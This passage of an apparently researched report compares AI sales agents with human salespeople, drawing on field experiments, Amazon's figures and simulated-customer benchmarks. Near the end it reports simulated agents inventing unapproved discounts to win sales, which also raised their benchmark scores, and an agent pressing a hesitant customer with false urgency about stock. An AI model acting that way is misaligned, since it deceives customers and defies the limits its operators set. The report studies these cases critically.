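A better test would randomly assign some salespeople to follow a fixed script and let others adapt, then compare their sales. The call-center experiment came fairly close because it paired salespeople at random. But partners could exchange any kind of advice, including product facts or a better opening line, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from adapting.

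The difference in sales implied by a correlation of 0.27 depends on how much sales vary between salespeople. If the standard deviation is 30% of average sales, a salesperson one standard deviation more adaptive than average would be expected to sell about 8% more, not 27% more. With the adjusted correlation of 0.12, the difference would be about 4%. These differences would be the effect of adapting only if the entire relationship were causal.

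### How customers come to trust a salesperson

The couple in the mattress shop can't easily check whether a mattress will sag in three years, so they have to decide whether to believe the salesperson. They also have to decide whether to tell her about the sore back. Trust therefore affects both how much she can learn from them and how much weight they give her advice.

*An Examination of the Nature of Trust in Buyer-Seller Relationships* (Doney and Cannon, 1997) describes several ways buyers decide whether to trust a seller. They can work out what the seller would lose by cheating. After repeated dealings, they can also predict the seller's behavior from promises kept or broken. They judge whether the seller is able to do what she says and whether she wants them to end up with a good product. They can also rely on a friend's recommendation or the shop's reputation.

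Ramsey and Sohi (1997), in *Listening to Your Customers*, studied how customers respond when they feel a salesperson has heard them. Customers take being heard as a sign of effort and competence, largely regardless of what the salesperson then proposes. A mattress salesperson who asks about a customer's sore back therefore gains some trust as well as information, even if she was going to recommend the same mattress to everyone.

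Trust seems to have a moderate effect on buying, according to *Customer Trust in the Salesperson* (Swan, Bowers and Richardson, 1999), a meta-analysis of customers' attitudes, intentions and behavior. The paper also concluded that salespeople have only a modest influence over whether customers trust them, which makes sense if much of that trust comes from the company or from past experience.

Trust seems to matter more for future business than for today's sale. Doney and Cannon surveyed more than 200 purchasing managers and found that those who trusted a supplier expected to keep dealing with it. But trust did not predict which supplier they had chosen for a current purchase once the study accounted for past experience and the supplier's performance. In *Relationship Quality in Services Selling*, Crosby, Evans and Cowles (1990) found something similar among life insurance customers. Future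 sales opportunities depended mostly on trust and satisfaction, while turning those opportunities into sales depended more on the salesperson's expertise and similarity to the customer.

Both studies used surveys, so some of the trust may result from good purchases rather than cause them. Still, if the studies are roughly right, an experiment that only counts purchases made during one visit will miss much of the benefit of a trusted salesperson and much of the harm from losing that trust.

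### The discount for an ulterior motive

Customers know that salespeople usually gain from a sale. *The Effects of Sales Message and Suspicion of Ulterior Motives on Salesperson Evaluation* (DeCarlo, 2005) found that customers discount a pitch that makes them suspect an ulterior motive, and that this can cancel the benefit of a message that otherwise fits them well.

A simple calculation shows why discounting is reasonable. Imagine a shopper who thinks there is a 50% chance that a jacket suits him. An honest salesperson would praise it only if it did, while a pushy one would praise it regardless. If s is the chance that this salesperson is pushy, then after hearing the praise he should believe:

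> probability that the jacket suits him = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × s) = 1 / (1 + s)

If a customer is sure that the salesperson is honest, he can be certain that her praise is true. If he thinks there is an even chance that she is pushy, he should be 67% confident. If he is sure that she is pushy, he should remain 50% confident, as he was before she spoke, because she would have said the same thing whether or not it was true.

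The same reasoning explains why advice against the seller's interest is so persuasive. A pushy salesperson normally wouldn't recommend the cheaper jacket. But a clever one could give up a small sale to win trust for a larger one, so this signal isn't perfectly reliable either.

Real customers don't always make this adjustment. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, compared people in a sales conversation with people observing it. When the salesperson's motive wasn't obvious, those in the conversation found the salesperson more sincere than the observers did, apparently because the conversation took up their attention. When the motive was obvious, both groups noticed it. A salesperson may therefore avoid this adjustment by keeping the customer occupied with the conversation, as well as by being honest.

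### What software could copy

Product knowledge is the easiest of these advantages to give to software. An AI agent can have access to the whole catalogue and every earlier conversation with a customer, while a shop assistant may not remember last week's visitors. But the knowledge Verbeke and colleagues measured also includes sizing up the customer, which may be harder when the agent sees only typed messages. The mattress seller noticed someone turning over price tags, which an agent wouldn't see in a chat window.

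An AI agent can also answer the fiftieth question as fully as the first, at any hour. Human salespeople get tired, and their time is expensive, so they often give up on someone who seems unlikely to buy. But the recorded business calls suggest that pushing does the most damage late in a conversation, so an agent's ability to keep going could backfire if the company uses it to keep pushing then.

A shop can lend some of its reputation to software, as it does to new staff, but a personal relationship is harder to replace. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of Relationship Marketing* (Palmatier, Dant and colleagues, 2006), a meta-analysis, found that building relationships works better when customers have a relationship with an individual person than when they have one with the company. One possible reason is accountability. A salesperson who lies about a mattress risks embarrassment, a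 lost commission or even her job. Software faces none of these risks, so a customer has to consider what the company behind it could lose. Whether people trust machine sellers in practice is a separate question.

Human sellers also affect customers before they say anything. Delecourt, Doering and Ng (2026) set up identical stalls in two open-air markets in India, with sellers trained to behave the same way. Women attracted 41% more customers than men. Customers were also more likely to bargain with the women and to chat with them about other things.

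Social pressure is probably the human salesperson's hardest advantage for software to reproduce. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) measured its effect on door-to-door charity collections. Some households received a flyer announcing the visit, with a box they could tick to avoid being disturbed. This reduced giving by 28% to 42%, mostly by removing donations under $10. Many people had apparently been giving small amounts because it was unpleasant to refuse someone at the door. Shoppers may likewise feel they should buy something from a salesperson who has spent an hour with them, but they can close a chat window without embarrassment. An AI agent may therefore lose some sales that a person would have made, including some that the buyer would have regretted.

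## How much does adding an AI agent to a shop raise sales?

Some of the best evidence comes from the platform that Fang and colleagues studied, which sells to shoppers in more than 100 countries. Between September 2023 and June 2024, it tested generative AI in seven parts of its business. In each experiment, it used the AI version for a random share of customers (or, in one case, products) and its usual practice for the rest. Fang and colleagues had detailed sales data for five of the seven experiments. The intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

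| Use of AI | Usual practice | Change in sales | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | Notice that no service was available | +16.3% | 5% to 28% |
| Interpreting search queries | Basic translation | +2.9% | 0.1% to 5.7% |
| Writing product descriptions | Human descriptions, often short or missing | +2.1% | 0.4% to 3.7% |
| Writing phone notifications | About 2,000 messages written by staff | +1.6% | −5% to 8% |
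| Rewriting titles for Google adverts | Sellers' own titles | −4.5% | −13% to 3% |

The other two uses were translating live chats for service staff and helping sellers contest chargebacks (payments that a customer wants reversed). The platform's own analysts reported that translation raised customer satisfaction by 5.2% and that the help with chargebacks raised sellers' success rate in disputes by 15%, but they gave no measure of uncertainty.

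Only the chatbot was a sales agent, but the other experiments suggest that AI adds most where the shop had little in place before. AI-written descriptions increased sales by 6.5% for products that had fewer than 50 words of text, but made almost no difference for products that already had more. When AI rewrote advert titles that sellers had already tuned to attract clicks, it tended to drop popular phrases such as "New Arrival", and the adverts got 10% fewer clicks.

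### Answering shoppers who would have got no reply

The chatbot experiment ran through September and October 2023 and covered only products that the platform sold itself. The platform reserved its limited human staff for problems after a sale, so people who asked a question before buying normally got an automatic notice that nobody could help. In the experiment, 15,457 of these people still got the notice, and 29,157 got a chatbot that could discuss features, prices, stock and delivery in many languages.

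Sales per shopper rose about 16%, from about $1.69 to $1.96. The chatbot very probably helped, but the interval is wide enough that the true gain could be about 5% or well over 25%.

The increase came from more people buying. The conversion rate rose from 6.0% to 7.3%, which is about 13 extra buyers for every 1,000 people who asked a question. Everyone assigned to the chatbot was exposed to it, so the persuasion rate is the increase of 0.0131 divided by 0.94, the share who would not have bought without the chatbot, which gives 1.4%.

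Average cart value fell by 4.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. If the people who would have bought anyway spent as much as before, the extra buyers spent about $21 each, compared with $28 for the rest. In that case, the average fell only because the chatbot brought in buyers who spent less.

Some shoppers in this experiment may have left in annoyance when they saw the notice that nobody would answer their question, which would make the chatbot look better than it was. Fang and colleagues respond by comparing human staff alone with human staff plus AI, which sold 11.5% more. They treat this as a conservative lower bound on the chatbot's effect. But this comparison measures what AI adds to a staffed chat service, so it can't show how much of the 16.3% came from annoyance. The 16.3% figure may therefore be too high for a shop with no chat button, where nobody would be annoyed in this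 way.

The experiment also can't show whether the chatbot led to new purchases or just earlier ones that people would have made a few months later anyway. Shoppers may also have moved some of their spending from other shops, which would raise the platform's sales without people buying more overall. Two of the researchers were consultants for the platform during the project, and a third worked there.

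### Did buyers regret it?

Fang and colleagues found that buyers in the chatbot group returned products at a 2% higher rate over the following year, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their share of four- and five-star ratings was 4.5% higher, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

This is reassuring, but only about 3,000 people bought anything, and the interval for returns runs from a 9% fall to a 14% rise. The extra buyers were also only about 18% of all buyers in the chatbot group, so their returns had a limited effect on the overall rate. If they had returned products twice as often as other buyers, the overall rate would have risen by about 18%, which is outside that interval, but if they had returned them one and a half times as often, it would have risen by only 9%, which is within it. So the experiment is good evidence against widespread regret, but it could have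 missed a moderate amount among the people whose decisions the chatbot changed.

Three of the other uses had enough buyers for a more precise estimate. Returns fell by 3.9% with AI-written descriptions, 11.4% with AI-written notifications, and 1.4% with AI-interpreted searches, though the 1.4% drop could easily be chance.

### Larger gains for inexperienced shoppers

The chatbot increased sales by 28% among people who had spent little on the platform in the previous month, compared with 7% among those who had spent more, though this gap is only marginally significant. When Fang and colleagues divided shoppers by how long they had been registered or how often they logged in, the differences were in the same direction but could easily be due to chance.

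The percentages also make the two groups' responses look more different than they were. The chatbot added about 1.3 buyers per 100 shoppers in each group, but this was a larger percentage increase for the low spenders because fewer of them would have bought without it. It therefore seems to have been about equally effective in both groups at persuading people who would not otherwise have bought.

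The evidence that sales rise more among inexperienced shoppers is stronger for the other uses of AI. AI product descriptions raised sales by 5.6% among low spenders but not among high spenders, and AI search showed a similar gap. Both differences were much too large to be chance.

The chatbot also raised the conversion rate more for less popular products (30%) than for popular ones (10%). This would make sense if it mainly supplied information, since popular products usually have plenty of reviews that answer shoppers' questions.

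### From people with questions to the whole shop

If people who ask a question account for a tenth of a shop's sales, a 16.3% gain among them would raise total sales by about 1.6%, assuming the chatbot has no effect on anyone else. Tannenbaum's trial on 100 websites doesn't require this calculation because it counts every visitor.

Fang and colleagues estimate that the four uses of AI with positive results were together worth about $5 per consumer per year, which is probably too high for a typical customer. The chatbot's share, up to $1.64, assumes that each consumer asks it a pre-purchase question every two months. The largest share, $2.63, comes from search, which the platform tested for nine days at a time on people searching in Arabic, Japanese or Polish. The platform chose these languages because its existing translation handled them poorly, so the gains would probably be smaller in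 English.

These results are also old by the standards of AI. The platform tested its chatbot less than a year after ChatGPT came out, and current models are far more capable. A better agent would presumably answer more questions correctly and so increase sales more. But shoppers can now take their questions to a general chatbot, which leaves less for the shop's own agent to add. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

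### Why Amazon's figures look so much better

Amazon's published comparisons suggest much larger effects than the randomized experiment. Rufus users were 60% more likely to complete a purchase than other shoppers, while the platform's chatbot raised the conversion rate by 22% in the experiment. The gap is even wider for spending per order. Amazon's latest figure, reported by Digital Commerce 360, is 50% more for US users of Alexa for Shopping, while the experiment's interval for cart value runs from a 12% fall to a 3% rise.

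Orders that involve Amazon's assistant could be 50% larger even if it had no influence, because people may ask for advice more often about expensive products like televisions than about cheap ones like batteries. This explanation is simpler than the assistant making orders 50% larger, which would be surprising when the chatbot in the randomized experiment didn't make them larger at all. Amazon's assistant is newer and probably better than that chatbot, though, so its effect could be larger.

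The comparison also changes as different people start using the assistant. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of people who had used it in the past year grew from more than 350 million to more than 400 million, and the gap in spending per order grew from 40% to 50%. The assistant may have improved, or the newer users may have been bigger spenders. Customer Experience Dive (2026) reported that shoppers who try Alexa+, Amazon's general assistant, join the Prime membership program at nearly 25% higher rates. That figure has the same problem, because people who try one Amazon service are probably more interested in the others.

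Amazon's estimate of incremental sales is harder to dismiss because it is meant to count only the sales that Rufus added. Modern Retail (2026) reports that the estimate rose to nearly $12 billion a year and that 300 million people used Rufus in 2025, which works out to about $40 per user. If Rufus had the same 16.3% effect as the platform's chatbot, each user would otherwise have spent an average of about $245 a year on the products they asked about. That seems possible for Amazon customers, so the estimate isn't absurd.

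Particle.news' *Amazon Says Rufus AI Shopping Assistant Is On Track* says the earlier $10 billion projection was based on "downstream impact," meaning purchases made within seven days of a conversation with Rufus. If someone asks about tents on Monday and buys one on Friday, the purchase falls within that window whether or not Rufus affected it. Amazon could measure Rufus's effect by hiding the assistant from a random group of customers and publishing the difference in sales.

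### Shoppers who arrive from ChatGPT

Studies of general chatbots have a similar measurement problem. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) compared visitors who clicked through from ChatGPT with those who came from search engines, emails, adverts and other channels, using data from 973 shopping sites over the year ending in August 2025. Kaiser was employed by Grips Intelligence, which supplied the data.

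ChatGPT accounted for less than 0.2% of traffic. In the last six months of the data, about 1.1% of visits from ChatGPT ended in a purchase, compared with 1.5% of all visits. After adjusting for differences between websites, devices and months, Kaiser and Schulze found that visitors from unpaid search results were 13% more likely to buy than those from ChatGPT. Visitors from affiliate links, which pay another website for sending customers, were 86% more likely to buy. Only visitors from paid social media adverts were less likely to buy than those from ChatGPT, by 53%.

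Some industry reports had found the opposite. In one that Kaiser and Schulze cite, 15.9% of ChatGPT visitors to a single site converted, compared with 1.8% of visitors from search. Another report, by Adobe, however, found that AI traffic converted at a 9% lower rate than other traffic. Results from one site can be unusual, so the results from the 973 sites are a better guide to the average.

Even a perfectly accurate average wouldn't show how much ChatGPT influences purchases. Someone who clicks a link in a shop's email has often bought there before, while someone who asks ChatGPT about espresso machines may still be deciding whether to get one. The email would have a higher conversion rate than ChatGPT even if it changed nobody's mind. For this reason, the researchers call their study descriptive.

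The study may also undercount the purchases that ChatGPT influences, because it assigns each purchase to the last link the buyer clicked. A person who chooses an espresso machine with ChatGPT's help and types in the shop's address the next day counts as a direct visitor. ChatGPT could therefore strongly influence what people buy even if few buyers reach shops through its links.

Visitors from ChatGPT did better on sites with complex products, such as vehicles and financial services, where they were more likely to buy than visitors from unpaid search. This could mean that ChatGPT's advice is more useful for difficult decisions, but people who seek such advice may also be more serious about buying. The conversion rate for visitors from ChatGPT rose over the year while their average order shrank, so revenue per visit grew only moderately. All of this was before ChatGPT carried advertising.

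### Adding AI to human staff

The platform also tested its chatbot against human staff, and against a combination in which the chatbot answered first and passed unresolved questions to a person. Fang and colleagues report these tests as separate comparisons, but the results can be combined into one comparison of four groups. The table gives approximate values calculated from their estimates.

| Who answered | Shoppers | Share who bought | Sales per shopper | Sales compared with no service |
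|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15,457 | 6.0% | $1.69 | |
| Human staff | 15,579 | 7.4% | $1.89 | +12% |
| Chatbot | 29,157 | 7.3% | $1.96 | +16% |
| Chatbot, then human staff if needed | 14,888 | 7.8% | $2.11 | +25% |

Most of the chatbot's benefit seems to come from answering shoppers at all, since human staff raised the conversion rate by almost the same amount. The combination had the best results, and Fang and colleagues conclude that AI and human staff strongly complement each other. Economists strictly define complements as things that add more together than the sum of what each adds alone. The combination added $0.42 per shopper, slightly less than the sum of about $0.20 from human staff and $0.27 from the chatbot. The combination's lead over the chatbot alone could also be due to chance. Passing difficult questions to a person probably helps, but the evidence for this is fairly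 weak.

Companies can also have AI suggest replies for human staff to send. *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2025) studied a company that gave its chat staff such a tool at different times during 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The timing was unrelated to each person's experience or previous speed, so staff who didn't have the tool yet served as a comparison group.

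Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes an experiment with 138 staff and more than 250,000 conversations. With the AI tool, staff replied 22% faster, and their messages scored higher for empathy and information. New staff benefited most, and the tool was equivalent to nearly five months of experience. But speed sometimes backfired, because customers suspected they were still talking to a machine when a person replied very quickly after a chatbot had failed to help.

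Zhang and Narayandas mainly measured response times and customers' mood, not sales. Customers who wanted to cancel a subscription became noticeably happier when staff had the AI tool, which helped staff find out why customers were leaving and suggest alternatives. Suggesting alternatives is close to selling, but happier customers may still cancel. The study therefore supports the idea that AI can make human staff better at conversation, but it doesn't show how much more they would sell.

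The platform's four groups allow a more direct comparison of AI and human sellers, but the result is inconclusive. The chatbot sold 3.7% more than human staff, with an interval from 6% less to 14% more. Fang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot matched human service, but the interval includes differences large enough to matter to a shop. The human staff were also providing customer service, which the platform normally used only for problems after a sale. Salespeople trained and paid to sell might have done considerably better.

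## Do AI agents outsell human salespeople facing the same customers?

A fair test of whether AI agents can outsell people randomly assigns customers to either an AI agent or a professional salesperson. Only a few experiments have done this, and their results differ. AI agents roughly matched people at selling loans by phone and at chatting with online shoppers, but did much worse at getting borrowers to pay overdue debts.

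### Selling loans by phone before ChatGPT

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) analyzes an experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to get a sales call from either a person or a bot. The caller offered to renew a loan and followed a script closely. Some human callers were proficient and others were inexperienced. Some customers who got the bot learned before the conversation that it was a machine, some learned later, and some never did.

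When the bot didn't disclose that it was a bot, it sold as well as the proficient workers and four times as well as the inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%, which implies that it sold about 0.8 times as much as the inexperienced workers (4 × 0.203).

The disclosed bot was as competent as the undisclosed one, but customers were curt with it, ended the calls sooner, and judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The negative effect of disclosure was smaller when the disclosure came later, and among customers who had used AI before. Many more people have used AI now than in 2019, so the effect may have shrunk.

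This bot was much simpler than today's agents, and its task was fairly easy. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* that the loan offer was attractive and that customers responded within about a minute. That left hardly any room for adaptive selling. The experiment shows that software can deliver a short script as well as a good salesperson, which the inexperienced workers apparently couldn't do. But it can't show how an agent would handle a hesitant customer with unexpected questions, or whether customers were later glad they had renewed the loan.

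### Chatting with online shoppers in 2026

Tannenbaum's trial on 100 websites tested Javo, a modern agent that told every visitor it was an AI. Javo is a language model with extra training on 4.6 million commercial conversations. It belongs to Tannenbaum's company, AISO Boost, so Tannenbaum stood to gain a lot from reporting a good result.

From May to September 2026, the sites randomly divided 14.8 million visitors into groups. About 5.6 million could chat with Javo, 5.7 million could chat with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and 2.6 million had no agent. On the 20 sites that already employed chat staff, another 0.9 million could chat with a person.

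Those 20 sites sold furniture, beauty products, hotel rooms and vacation rentals. Their 59 chat staff had a median of 25 months in the job and kept their usual hours, tools and incentives. The comparison with Javo covers only visitors who arrived while the staff were on duty.

Of the people who chatted with Javo, 11.26% went on to buy or book, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with staff. Javo's rate was 0.5% higher in relative terms, with a 95% interval from 5.0% lower to 6.0% higher. Customers rated their conversations 4.42 out of 5 with Javo and 4.43 with staff.

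Compared with having no agent, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% (interval 5.1% to 14.9%) on the 85 sites that took orders or bookings. It raised the conversion rate by 8.0% across all 100 sites.

Buyers returned 4.0% of orders in the Javo group and 4.1% in the group with no agent, so there is no sign of widespread regret. However, the extra buyers were only about 7% of all buyers in the Javo group, so they could have returned products more than twice as often as everyone else without raising the overall return rate by more than half a percentage point, the limit Tannenbaum had set in advance.

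Tannenbaum also had an AI model label what each seller did in the conversations. Human coders checked the labels for 600 conversations and mostly agreed with them.

| | Javo | GPT-5.2 agent | Human staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about needs before recommending anything | 82% | 61% | 81% |
| Tied a recommendation to a stated need | 78% | 58% | 72% |
| Resolved an objection | 60% | 39% | 57% |
| Proposed a concrete next step | 88% | 68% | 78% |
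| Median messages per conversation | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Cost per conversation | $0.06 | $0.14 | $3.40 |

By these measures, Javo sold in much the same way as the human staff, while the GPT-5.2 agent asked less and recommended more vaguely, even though a professional sales trainer had spent 14 hours writing extra instructions for it. These habits may explain the difference in sales, but they could also result from it, since a customer who is about to buy gives the seller more opportunities to propose a next step. The cost given for Javo is the cost of computing and monitoring, not the price a shop would pay AISO Boost.

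Javo converted 21.6% more of the people it chatted with than the GPT-5.2 agent did. This comparison is cleaner than the one with human staff, because the two agents had the same chat window and greeting. Together, the two comparisons suggest that the GPT-5.2 agent sold about 17% less per conversation than human staff (1.005 / 1.216 = 0.83), though this figure is rough because the comparisons cover different sites and hours. GPT-5.2 was the best general-purpose model in a pilot test in April 2026, and newer ones may do better.

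### Do the trial's numbers fit together?

Tannenbaum reports no independent statistical review and no registration of the study, although an appendix lists deviations from a "registered plan". The best available check is therefore to compare the results with each other and with the design, and several of the results are hard to reconcile.

The least serious problem is that the standard for calling Javo as good as human staff differs between the design and the results. The design required the interval for the difference in conversion to stay above −10%, and the results use a limit of −7%. Javo passes either way, since the lower end of its interval is −5.0%. But the appendix doesn't mention the change, which makes it harder to trust that nothing else changed.

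A bigger problem is that different kinds of people may have chatted with Javo and with the staff. Only 5.8% of visitors who could chat with a person did so, compared with 8.1% of those who could chat with Javo across all the sites. Some shoppers may prefer to ask a machine a quick question. Tannenbaum planned to account for this by calculating best and worst cases, and by comparing everyone who was offered each option, whether or not they chatted, but the results include neither analysis.

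If the 8.1% also applies to the 20 staffed sites, and everyone willing to chat with a person would also chat with Javo, then about 28% of Javo's customers wouldn't have chatted with a person. If none of that 28% bought, Javo converted 15.7% of the rest, far more than the staff's 11.2%. If all of Javo's buyers came from that 28%, it converted none of the rest. Both extremes are very unlikely, but they show that the match between 11.26% and 11.20% is much weaker evidence of equal skill than it looks.

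The revenue results are also strange. Revenue per visitor with Javo was 10.0% higher than with no agent and 16.9% higher than with the GPT-5.2 agent, which implies that the GPT-5.2 agent lowered revenue by about 6% (1.100 / 1.169 = 0.94). We would expect a 2026 model to do at least as well as the 2023 chatbot that Fang and colleagues tested, which raised sales. Some of the drop could be noise, since a rough 95% interval runs from −12% to just above zero, and a bad agent could drive customers away. Tannenbaum had the data to compare the GPT-5.2 agent with no agent directly, but doesn't report that comparison.

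The 16.9% increase in revenue is suspiciously large in any case, because only 8% of visitors chatted with either agent. If the agents didn't affect anyone else and order sizes were the same, a 21.6% increase in conversion among these visitors could raise total revenue by 16.9% only if they accounted for 78% of revenue. When planning the trial, Tannenbaum assumed that 2.2% of all visitors and 8% of those who chatted would buy. People who chatted would then make up about 29% of buyers, and total revenue would rise by only about 6%. For it to rise by 16.9%, their orders would also have to be about 30% larger with Javo than with the GPT-5.2 agent. The trial was meant to measure order sizes, but the results don't include them. Tannenbaum had forecast an increase of 1% to 4% for this comparison.

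Other oddities may just be clerical errors. The paper gives 8.2 million visitors for both the analysis of 85 sites and the analysis of all 100. It also reports exactly the same average effect on revenue, with the same interval, whether or not larger sites are given more weight. Such a match would be unlikely if the effect varied between sites, as Tannenbaum says it did.

The trial also ended on September 30, and the paper appeared on October 20. By then, customers had had less than 30 days to return anything bought after September 20, and guests could still cancel hotel bookings for later dates. The return and cancellation rates may therefore be slightly too low, but this probably matters little for the main result because it affects all groups and only the last few days of a five-month trial.

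The trial is modest evidence that a well-designed agent can sell almost as well as ordinary chat staff, even when customers know it is an AI. This is more believable because the chatbot that Fang and colleagues tested also sold about as much as human staff. The trial is weaker evidence for the size of Javo's advantage over the GPT-5.2 agent. That estimate depends on the trial's least consistent numbers, and it is also the result that would benefit AISO Boost most.

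### Collecting overdue debts

Choi and colleagues found that AI callers did clearly worse than people at collecting debts for a Chinese online lender, which used both to phone borrowers who had missed a payment. Like a salesperson, a debt collector has to talk someone into paying, although these borrowers weren't buying anything.

Each month, the lender randomly selected 10% of the larger debts owed by people who had fallen behind for the second time. Human callers made all the calls for half of these debts, while the AI made the calls for the other half for the first four days before human callers took over. By then, the AI had collected 24% less than the human callers, a gap of 12 percentage points in the share of the overdue amount collected. The gap shrank to 2 points within five days of human callers taking over, but it never closed. A year later, the borrowers who had first heard from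 the AI had still repaid about 1% less.

These borrowers were also more likely to miss later payments, by 2.3 percentage points for the next monthly payment and 1.3 points for the twelfth. Four days of AI calls therefore seem to have damaged the lender's relationship with its customers for at least a year.

Any ineffective caller might do the same damage, so Choi and colleagues looked at borrowers whose first call came on a weekend or from an inexperienced person. These borrowers also paid less at first, but they caught up, mostly within days. This suggests the AI did something worse than make a poor first call. But even the inexperienced callers collected much more than the AI, so we don't know whether an equally ineffective person would have done lasting damage.

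The lender left debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with the AI permanently, while people took over larger ones by the sixth day, so Choi and colleagues also compared debts just above and just below this limit. After a month, the lender had collected 9 percentage points less on the debts it left with the AI, and after a year, it had still collected about 5 points less. After the first few days, the lender was also more likely to call the parents or colleagues of borrowers with larger debts. Part of the gap comes from this harsher tactic rather than from better conversation.

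On the first day, hardly any calls went to borrowers' relatives or colleagues, so that day's results better reflect how the conversations differed. In the first call each borrower answered, the AI got a promise to pay from 44% of borrowers, 21 percentage points fewer than human callers did. Borrowers also kept fewer of the promises they made to the AI. Those who had promised the AI were 20 percentage points less likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who had promised a person, even though a promise to a person allowed an extra day to pay.

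The AI's calls were about half a minute shorter, but borrowers weren't more likely to hang up on it in the first ten seconds, so the problem wasn't simply that people refused to talk to a machine. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep a promise to an AI. That would fit with the social pressure DellaVigna, List and Malmendier found in door-to-door charity collections.

*AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) compared reactions to human and AI debt collectors among 3,514 people in 11 European countries. People felt less judged by the AI, according to Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors*. That is probably more pleasant for borrowers, but if people pay partly because they fear being judged, it could also help explain why AI collects less.

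### Why did AI sell loans well but collect debts badly?

One possible reason is that the lender's AI had an obviously synthetic voice, so borrowers could tell they were talking to a machine. That may have put them off, as it did customers in the loan experiment when the bot disclosed itself. Another possible reason is that customers could gain from renewing a loan on attractive terms, while paying an overdue debt is mostly a sacrifice. Because the two experiments differ in both respects, we can't tell from them which matters more. Javo's results suggest that customers will buy from what they know is an AI, at least when they came to the site to shop.

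The lender's AI was also primitive. It sorted each reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script. The study's cases date from 2021 and 2022. A modern agent could hold a much better conversation and might sound human.

The largest upgrade to the AI during the study raised the amount it collected in its first four days by 3 percentage points. Human callers then collected less when they took over, apparently because the upgraded AI had already dealt with the easier cases. Most of the gain disappeared within a day, and Choi and colleagues found no sign that the upgrade reduced the lasting damage.

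The AI wasn't clearly cheaper overall. With the callers' pay subtracted, it roughly matched people on small debts but still did slightly worse on larger ones. This leaves out the cost of recruiting, training and managing more than 2,000 callers, and of developing the AI.

### Selling to simulated customers

Researchers can test many more agents if software plays the customer. *Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SalesLLM, a test in which an agent tries to sell a financial product or consumer good to a simulated customer. The agent gets a score out of 10, based half on how interested the customer seems at the end and half on an AI model's rating of how well the agent sold.

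Su and colleagues also gave the test in Chinese to human salespeople with at least a year of experience, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the customer. The salespeople scored 6.33 on average. Five of the 15 AI models scored higher, led by DeepSeek-Chat and GLM-4.6 at 6.74, and the other ten scored lower. The researchers stress that the best models matched typical salespeople, not experts.

GPT-4o, however, was fairly easy to persuade as a customer, and in a separate check it slipped into acting as the salesperson in about 17% of its turns. Su and colleagues therefore trained their own simulated customer, CustomerLM, on more than 8,000 sales conversations. CustomerLM resisted for longer, and using it considerably changed how the models ranked. For example, GLM-4-9B rose from eighth to first in the Chinese-language ranking.

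The original study didn't test human salespeople against CustomerLM, but Tannenbaum did, in English. Salespeople with one to three years of experience scored 6.13, slightly above the 6.03 scored by the best of the original study's 15 models. Those with five or more years scored 6.88, and Javo scored 7.01. Whether AI models outsell ordinary salespeople in simulations therefore depends on the language and on who plays the customer.

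These scores also seem to predict real sales poorly. The best general-purpose model in Tannenbaum's simulations scored 6.21, just above the people with one to three years of experience. But on real websites, the GPT-5.2 agent seems to have sold noticeably less than staff with about that much experience.

*SmartSalesBench* (Teja, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) simulates customers who resist buying Samsung phones for up to 20 turns. It included no human sellers, but it shows how much a simulated conversion rate can depend on the model that generates the conversations. The rate ranged from 24% to 73% across four small models. Teja and colleagues considered the 73% unrealistic because that model's customers gave in too easily, and they used the model with the lowest rate for their main experiments.

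Simulations are more useful for studying how agents try to sell. Su and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes invented discounts to win a sale, despite instructions to stick to the approved offers. An agent's score rises when simulated customers accept these false discounts, even though the same tactic would mislead real customers.

In another case, an agent returned to a customer who had asked for more time and pressed them with a limited-time discount and claims that stock was running out. CustomerLM went from politely putting the agent off to refusing outright, while GPT-4o stayed polite. CustomerLM's reaction fits better with the recorded sales calls studied by Balducci and colleagues, in which late pushes backfired.

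An agent that follows the rules may make slightly fewer sales. A version of Javo that Tannenbaum trained without "constraint data" scored slightly higher than the normal version on SalesLLM, at 7.13. But in a separate test of retail customer service, it completed only 58% of the tasks, compared with 73% for the normal version. A company that judged agents only by their sales might choose the less reliable one.

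### Voice agents and livestream hosts

In *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales*, Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues (2025) tried to copy good human salespeople. They sampled about 1,000 recorded sales calls, studied the best ones closely, and turned what they learned into instructions for a voice agent based on Google's Gemini. An actor then played three customers, one cooperative, one skeptical about the price and one annoyed, in calls with both the agent and a human salesperson. Seven people rated the recordings on 22 criteria without being told which seller was the AI.

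The agent matched the human salesperson at opening the call and explaining the product, but it was worse at answering objections and pushing for a sale. This was partly because its instructions didn't clearly state that its goal was to book an appointment, and emphasized politeness so much that it let customers ramble. After the researchers fixed the instructions and trained the agent on some well-handled objections, its scores for answering objections and pushing for a sale rose by roughly 20%. With the most difficult customer, it was still slightly worse than the human salesperson.

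The raters judged how good the calls sounded, and nobody bought anything. Still, the results suggest that an AI agent may be better suited to some parts of a sale than others. *Human vs. Automated Sales Agents* also examines how customers' responses to people and software change between stages of a sale. A company could have an AI agent open calls and pass hesitant customers to a person, though the debt collection experiment suggests that a bad start may still affect customers after the person takes over.

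Companies have also begun to use AI hosts for livestream shopping, in which a host demonstrates and sells products on video. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025) cites early studies in which AI hosts performed competitively with human ones, but this doesn't show which sold more.

### The comparisons side by side

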